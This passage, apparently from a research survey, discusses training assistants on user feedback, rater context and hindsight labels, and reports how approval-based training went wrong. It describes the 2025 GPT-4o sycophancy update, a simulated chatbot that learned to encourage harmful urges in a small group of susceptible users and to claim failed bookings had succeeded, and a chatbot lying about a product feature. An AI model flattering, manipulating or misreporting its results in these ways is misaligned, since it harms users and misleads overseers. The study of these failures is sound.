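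To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues had Llama write new versions of the assistant's replies. A user's complaint about an original reply could therefore guide the rewriting of a new one the user never saw, so some complaints may not have fit the replies they were meant to correct.

Liu and colleagues got worse results from complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or using the complaint, and trained two older models on each set. With WildChat data, training on the answers that used complaints led to higher scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions, but lower scores on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. One model scored 31.8 on WildBench after this training, compared with 51.7 after training on the answers written from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained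 to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Complaints are difficult to learn from because they often contain facts that were missing from the request. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The vegan recipe is better for this user, but a model that learns to prefer it from the original request alone will give vegan recipes to everybody. Similarly, if the father of the feverish girl replied that she was born very early, the model should learn to ask parents about medical history, not to assume that every feverish child was premature.

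Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI model judge which complaints should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and it kept 47.9% of the complaints. They then had a large model and a small model improve the answers with and without the complaint.

| Answers improved | Model | Problem fixed without the complaint | Problem fixed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
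| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |
| Answers with planted errors | Large | 86% | 96% |
| Answers with planted errors | Small | 43% | 78% |

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations, because the researchers knew what was wrong. One planted error removed the condition from a database command, so it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. For real conversations, the researchers used an AI judge to decide whether an answer had addressed the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24).

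The researchers believe that earlier studies undervalued complaints because of how they compared answers. They took the cases in which only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and showed an AI judge the request and both answers, but not the complaint. For the large model's answers, the judge preferred the fixed one in only 55% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. Like a context-blind rater, the judge lacked the information it needed to credit an answer for solving the problem.

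Two other methods don't use comparisons. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), researchers trained a model to respond to a request more as it would after reading the user's follow-up. They needed no reward model or preference labels, and scores on standard tests improved. But this approach could also teach a model to overgeneralize, for example by making every pasta recipe vegan. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses this risk by restricting each lesson to the kinds of task it fits, since one message may call for several changes or for no lasting change.

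### Training for hearts

Unlike most complaints, approval usually doesn't show a developer what to change, and training for approval may increase it without improving the answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested this on users of Meta's chatbot, who can react to a reply with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot the following week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product may both click hearts and come back.

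Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive one, using a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most people who value an answer presumably click nothing.

They then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), and differed only in the weight they gave to hearts. Each version answered about a million prompts from real users.

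| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The highest weight produced 28% more hearts, but that was only 28 more per 100,000 replies, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score comes from a model trained on annotators' preferences, so the fall doesn't prove that users found the replies less helpful. But the increase in replies saying "bye" is hard to defend, because the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to people who hadn't finished. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

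Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a question about half as often. Some of the questions they dropped were empty offers of further help, but others might have brought out hidden context. In one example, a user says they are having a bad day. The untrained reply asks what is on their mind, while the reply that scored higher for hearts offers encouragement and a list of resources. Reassuring the father and wishing him well might earn a heart, but asking how early his daughter was born would be more useful.

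### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

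Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that the thumbs ratings and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, since it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 1 point higher. If each new signal has a weight of 0.3, adding either one alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.2 points. Adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1 points, even though each new signal passed when tested alone.

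OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices. These measure approval, so a model that has learned to win approval by flattery will look better on them.

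OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later said it would also test for sycophancy before each release and could block a release over a model's behavior even when trials with users looked good.

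### Harm to a small group of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user approval could produce behavior that is harder to notice than flattering everyone. The researchers trained a small Llama model with repeated rounds of KTO, using other AI models to play the users and give the feedback.

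In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when these susceptible users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

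An average satisfaction score would not expose such a model, because 98% of users get sound advice and the other 2% are pleased even though their advice is unsound. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too.

The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The simulated users rewarded bad advice far more predictably than real people would, and the models were small and are now old. The GPT-4o update later confirmed that feedback from real users can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. But OpenAI described a general change in behavior, so the episode doesn't show whether training on real feedback teaches models to single out susceptible people.

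### High ratings for risky conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how real users of Anthropic's Claude rated conversations that might weaken their judgment. The researchers looked for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, let the AI make a moral judgment for them, or let it decide on or script a personal action. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

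An AI model classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

The pattern changed when the conversation showed that harm had already happened. Users who had acted on the AI's words or adopted its value judgments often regretted it, and their thumbs-up rates were well below average. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, probably because most still held it and so hadn't noticed the harm.

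These ratings don't show that users preferred the risky replies to safer ones, because users rated whole conversations and saw no alternatives. People who want an AI to decide for them may also rate more generously than others. The randomized experiments on sycophantic advice are better evidence that agreement itself raises ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select the best. The selected replies were about as risky as the replies overall. The reward model was therefore more neutral than users' thumbs ratings, but it didn't reduce the risk either.

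### Keeping approval in check

Developers have good reasons to keep using this feedback. Han and colleagues point out that annotators following a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

Disapproval may also be safer to learn from than praise. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a model for fulfilling requests it should have refused, so they built their improved answers only from complaints. A developer could also use dislikes to find weak answers without training the assistant to get likes.

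Combining several reward signals works only if approval can't outweigh the others. Han and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 on hearts avoided the repeated goodbyes but slightly reduced helpfulness. They also suggest a stricter rule that would reward a likely heart only if the reply already scored high for helpfulness. A "bye" could then earn a reward when someone was leaving, but not in the middle of a conversation. This rule protects users only as far as the helpfulness scores, which come from outside raters, are accurate.

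Training on filtered feedback can improve a model more than training on all of it. When Jin and colleagues trained on every rewrite, performance on their test of user preferences rose by only 2.5 points. When they first removed low-quality requests and rewrites that scored below the original answer, it rose by 23.4 points.

Filtering the training data can also push a model toward subtler tricks. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and it learned to say the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. In the therapy setting, mixing in safety training data did little to reduce harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training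 data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

A filter can also reject correct labels because the reward model, like an outside rater, lacks information the user has. Without the fact behind the father's complaint, the reward model may score the corrected answer below the original, and the filter will then discard the label. Jin and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the reward model a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which would help only if those conversations contained the missing fact. Filtering by whether the complaint itself is credible would probably lose fewer such labels.

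### Consent and privacy

Feedback from real requests comes from conversations that people had for their own purposes. Tencent took its data from users who had opted in to letting the company use their logs for research and to improve its service. It removed identifying details and allows others to use the published test only for evaluation. WildChat offered free access to GPT models in exchange for users' logs. Users gave permission in both cases, but the data probably miss some people and some private topics, as paid studies do.

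Anthropic stores conversations for longer if users have rated them, which is why Sharma and colleagues could study a full year of rated conversations. A father who clicks thumbs-down to report a bad answer about his daughter may not realize that he is also extending how long the company stores her medical details. A short notice next to the button could tell him.

Anthropic's researchers limited their access to conversations by having AI models classify them and summarize them in groups, and they did not view any user's data without permission. This limited access is enough to measure how often something happens. Training is riskier because a model may later repeat what it learned, and Liu and colleagues warn that training on people's conversations could leak private information. The summaries of past conversations that Jin and colleagues used also bring together facts a user may have mentioned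 months apart.

Removing names and other identifying details reduces these risks, but it can make feedback misleading. If a filter deletes the father's mention of a rare condition, he may seem to have given a good answer a thumbs-down. A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people they write about, such as Maya's brother.

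## Telling raters about the requester, and asking requesters again later

A developer could improve preference labels by telling outside raters more about the requester's situation, or by asking requesters again after they have acted. A contractor comparing the two fever answers could judge them better if she knew that the girl was born very early and lives ninety minutes from a clinic. The girl's father could also give a better judgment two days later, once he knows how she is.

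### Follow-up questions with invented answers

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters get context missing from a question. For example, whether coffee is good for someone may depend on their blood pressure. The researchers used three AI models to classify whether each of 3,580 queries from Chatbot Arena, ExpertQA and three other collections needed more context. All three classified 1,881 queries as needing it.

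The models then wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each query, each with a set of possible answers. For a query about how long a child would take to speak with therapy, one follow-up question was how old the child was, with four age ranges to choose from. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models considered important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked a consistent set of answers, one per question, which formed a short description of an imaginary requester.

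People and AI models then compared answers from three pairs of assistants in three settings. In the first, neither the judges nor the assistants saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, the assistants also saw it before answering.

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of judges who gave the most common verdict. Human agreement was 66–71% without context, and context raised it in all six comparisons. Only the largest gain, 8.7 points, was statistically significant; the other five were between 2.7 and 5.3 points. AI judges gained between 2.7 and 10.9 points, and all of their gains were significant. Three people choosing at random between the first answer, the second answer and a tie would score 63% on this measure, so the human figures are less impressive than they look.

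The human judges who saw context also had to check both answers against every item in it before they chose. Some of their gain may therefore come from using a checklist.

More importantly, no real requester checked any of these verdicts. Suppose the invented context for the fever question said that the girl was born at full term. Raters who read it would probably agree more often, but they would be more consistently wrong about this girl. The experiment shows that raters can apply context consistently, but it can't show that context brings their choices closer to the requester's. For that, the context would have to come from the requester. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask for it or remember it from earlier conversations.

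Context also changed which assistant won. Each cell in this table gives the percentages of queries that the first and second assistants won, and the rest were ties.

| Assistants | Judges | No context | Only judges see context | Assistants and judges see context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Human | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | Human | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
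| | AI | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | Human | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

The human judges' winner never changed when only the judges saw the context, but it changed for two pairs when the assistants had also used it. Learning about the requester may not help a rater much if both answers ignore that information. Each figure for the human judges is based on fewer than 100 queries, so some of the smaller leads could be due to chance.

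Judges who saw context also cited style, length or formatting less often, by about 5 to 7 percentage points. This is encouraging because assistants can learn to produce an attractive style without becoming more useful.

### How much context to give

More context doesn't always make raters more consistent. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowd workers judge movie recommendations from 40 conversations after reading none, part or all of what came before. Agreement on whether a recommendation was relevant rose steadily with context, from a kappa of 0.53 to 0.70. Agreement on whether it was useful rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with part of the earlier conversation, then fell to 0.56 with all of it. To judge usefulness, workers also saw the movie seeker's next message, which sometimes seemed to conflict with what the seeker had said earlier.

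Workers without context gave more favorable ratings, apparently because they had no evidence against a recommendation. When Siro and colleagues added only the message in which the seeker first said what they wanted, agreement rose to 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness. Agreement was much lower (0.51 and 0.53) with GPT-4's descriptions of the seeker's needs. A developer might therefore do better to show raters the requester's own words than an AI's summary. But the study had no ratings from the seekers, so it too measured only consistency.

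If the context comes from a user's chat history, someone has to decide which facts matter. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had an AI model list lasting facts about real ChatGPT users. Three hired annotators and five AI models then judged whether each fact should affect the answer to a new request. The annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, and the AI models marked 40–60%. The AI models agreed with one another much more than with the annotators (average kappa of 0.60 versus 0.30).

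Some of the extracted facts were also doubtful. One model used a single translation request to infer that a user was learning French, and a fictional cover letter to infer that another user had five years of marketing experience. Such a profile might lead a rater to choose the wrong answer.

But the annotators weren't the users, and may have dismissed facts that mattered. Someone who knows little about fevers in premature babies, for example, might see no reason to mention a child's birth history. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, ideally, the person who receives an answer should judge how well it suits them.

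### Predicting one person's judgment

A developer could also have an AI judge predict what a particular requester would choose. Profiles slightly improved such predictions in the study by Dong and colleagues, but a person's earlier choices may be more informative.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested this on choices that Chatbot Arena visitors and PRISM participants had made between answers to their own requests. An AI model guessed which answer a person had preferred and explained why. The method kept the explanations that had led to correct guesses and used them to write a description of the person. It also selected the past choices that best helped predict the person's other choices.

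In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) predicted how satisfied people were with each reply in a conversation. Their 115 participants planned meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with a Chinese-language assistant and rated every reply from 1 to 5. The researchers assigned the tasks but told participants to follow their own needs and preferences. An AI judge predicted each person's ratings on one kind of task from notes on what had separated that person's 3s from 4s, and 4s from 5s, on the other kinds.

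*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to predict the judgments of outside raters. In the study, 32 trained annotators judged answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then watched a replay of their work and explained their choices aloud. The AI judge received up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments and predicted new ones.

| Whose judgment the AI predicted | Wrote the request? | Measure | Without personal data | With it |
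|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena visitors | Yes | Accuracy, two options | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| PRISM participants | Yes | Accuracy, two options | 54.4% | 57.8% |
| People planning with an assistant | Yes | Correlation with ratings | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Annotators, helpfulness | No | Accuracy, three options | 50.0% | 55.8% |
| Annotators, harmlessness | No | Accuracy, three options | 48.2% | 58.1% |

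The first two rows give results for the largest model that Ryan and colleagues tested, when it saw only the selected past choices. Neither demographic details nor a written description alone helped that model. Accuracy was low partly because the researchers kept only pairs of answers on which five AI judges strongly disagreed.

The gain in predicting satisfaction is harder to use for preference labels. Reusing the score a person had given to a similar earlier reply produced a correlation of 0.33, almost as high as the full method's 0.36. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning how generously each person rates. A generous rater gives both answers higher scores, so knowing how generous they are doesn't help predict which answer they prefer.

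He and colleagues found that annotators' spoken explanations helped most in predicting their verdicts, while records of their clicks and reading times often made predictions worse. The table shows their recommended setup. Averaged over all setups, their method was not significantly better than always guessing each annotator's most common verdict.

On PRISM, personal information improves predictions of participants' choices very little when researchers don't select contested pairs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found an improvement of at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general added 1.11 points. Participants typically had only six conversations, too few to measure their individual tastes well.

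Participants' specific requests predicted their ratings better than their general values did. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in other conversations. What participants said about the importance of qualities such as factuality did not predict how much weight they gave length. A developer who can ask a requester only one question might therefore ask what a good answer would look like.

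Some research never checks its predictions of people's preferences with those people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used the profiles of real PRISM participants but had GPT-4o play them and choose answers on their behalf. A model that predicts those choices well has learned GPT-4o's estimate of what such people want.

Past choices also can't reveal facts such as the girl's premature birth. If the assistant had learned about it in an earlier conversation, the judge would need the fact itself, as in the context-aware ratings of health conversations.

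### Judging with hindsight

Even the requester has to guess when he rates an answer immediately. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that his rating depends on how he expects things to turn out, and that the answer influences this expectation. Training on immediate ratings can therefore teach an assistant to make people too optimistic. A hindsight label avoids this because the requester gives it after seeing what followed.

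The difference between the two is which probabilities the person uses:

value in foresight = sum over outcomes of (probability the person expects × value)

value in hindsight = sum over outcomes of (actual probability × value)

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and no set in the store has it. Buying a suitable set would be worth +1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. A chatbot falsely says that one set is 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true. In foresight, buying the set has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the lie looks better than an honest answer, which is worth 0. In hindsight, the lie is worth −1.

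Collecting real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad advice may be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated them:

1. A chatbot that knows the prices and features of three products answers an AI model playing a customer, who must have one particular feature.
2. The customer buys a product or leaves.
3. The customer learns whether the purchase has the required feature.
4. The AI model compares two such visits and chooses the one with better service.
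5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices.

For comparison, they trained another chatbot on choices made without the third step. They used both a reward model and direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, each of whom received a shopping requirement and used one chatbot. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

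| Result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people much better.

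This is good evidence for hindsight in a simple setting, but the participants didn't need a television and learned the outcome within minutes. The hindsight labels used in training also came from an AI model. In a separate check of ten scenarios, the model's choice matched the majority of 30 people every time.

The simulation was easy to get right because a table listed every product's features. To simulate what would happen to the feverish girl, a model would need information about her birth. If it simulated an ordinary child instead, waiting would look like the right choice, and the judge would make the same mistake as a rater who lacked that information. Liang and colleagues propose adapting simulated outcomes to individual users, but they have not tested this.

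### Waiting for real outcomes

Real hindsight labels would include facts that no simulator knows, but some consequences take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues give a limit on the error from stopping early. If researchers follow two assistants' users for N periods, their estimate of the difference in value can be wrong by at most:

maximum error = γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

Here R is the gap between the best and worst possible result in one period, and γ is how much each period counts relative to the one before. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, the largest possible difference in total value is 10. Stopping after 10 periods could leave an error of 3.1, and stopping after 30 could leave an error of 0.4. The father may know enough after two days, but someone who changed careers might need years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

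People also drop out, and those who reply may have had different outcomes from those who don't. Suppose an answer helps 60 people and harms 40. If half of those it helped reply but only a quarter of those it harmed do, the developer hears from 30 people who were helped and 10 who were harmed. The answer then seems to help 75% of people instead of 60%. The bias could also run the other way if people with complaints are more eager to reply.

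Luck can distort hindsight labels even if everyone replies. Most feverish children recover, so most parents who were told to wait will be glad they did. If one child in 200 needed urgent care, 100 follow-ups would include no such child about 61% of the time. To show that waiting is dangerous, the developer would need to collect many hindsight labels and record how bad the bad outcomes were. Those labels could then show how unequal the stakes are, which simple comparisons do not.

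A bad outcome may also have little to do with the answer. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to find users who regretted acting on an AI's words. They told it to count regret only if the user linked it to the AI's influence, and to ignore regret that the user blamed on a human adviser or on their own independent choice. These rules prevent false alarms, but they miss people who never realize that the AI influenced them.

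Feedback with these problems is also hard for people to learn from. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), people learn less about when to trust an AI if feedback is late or noisy. The paper cites a survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, only six of which told participants how their decisions turned out.

### The answer nobody tried

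The father finds out what happened after one answer, but not what would have happened after the other. If he took his daughter to the clinic and she recovered, he can't tell whether she would have recovered at home. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats human preferences as comparisons with alternatives that people imagine. The father still has to imagine one of the two outcomes when he is asked again later.

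This gap caused a failure in Liang and colleagues' experiment. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and didn't mention a suitable model for $770. The dishwasher the customer bought had adjustable racks, so learning the outcome gave no reason to complain. The researchers also tried revealing full information about the options, which is possible in a simulated store but not in the father's case.

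Developers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning different answers to many people with similar requests and comparing their average outcomes. The follow-up study of personal advice similarly used a randomized comparison group. Randomization can show which kind of answer works better on average, but it doesn't produce a reliable label for one person's pair of answers. It would also be unethical if the developer already had good reason to think one of the answers was dangerous.

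### Experts for correctness, requesters for fit

An expert and a requester could also divide the work, with a pediatrician judging whether the fever answers are correct and the father judging how well they fit his needs.

The way a developer combines the two judgments can change which answer wins. Suppose a reassuring answer scores 0.2 for correctness and 0.9 for fit, while a more careful one scores 0.9 and 0.5. If correctness has a weight of 0.3 and fit 0.7, the reassuring answer wins by 0.69 to 0.62. If the developer first rejects every answer that scores below 0.8 for correctness, the careful one wins whatever the weights are. A minimum score for correctness therefore protects the girl better than a weighted average, as long as the pediatrician knows enough about her to apply it.

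Researchers have tested parts of this design. In two German studies, one by Armbruster and colleagues and one by Kremer and colleagues, patients and specialists rated the same medical answers. But those patients hadn't asked the questions, and both studies evaluated existing chatbots instead of training one on the combined ratings. In ExpertQA, the requester and the expert were the same person. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the participants who rated replies also marked which ones contained made-up information, but no expert checked whether they had missed any.

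*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends dividing annotation by dimension but does not test whether this produces better assistants. Developers could also let the pediatrician ask the father a few follow-up questions before she rates anything, using the question-and-answer format from *Contextualized Evaluations* with real answers instead of invented ones. Two days later, the developer could ask the father what he did and how his daughter was, then send his reply to the pediatrician, who could judge whether the advice had been sound or the family had been lucky.
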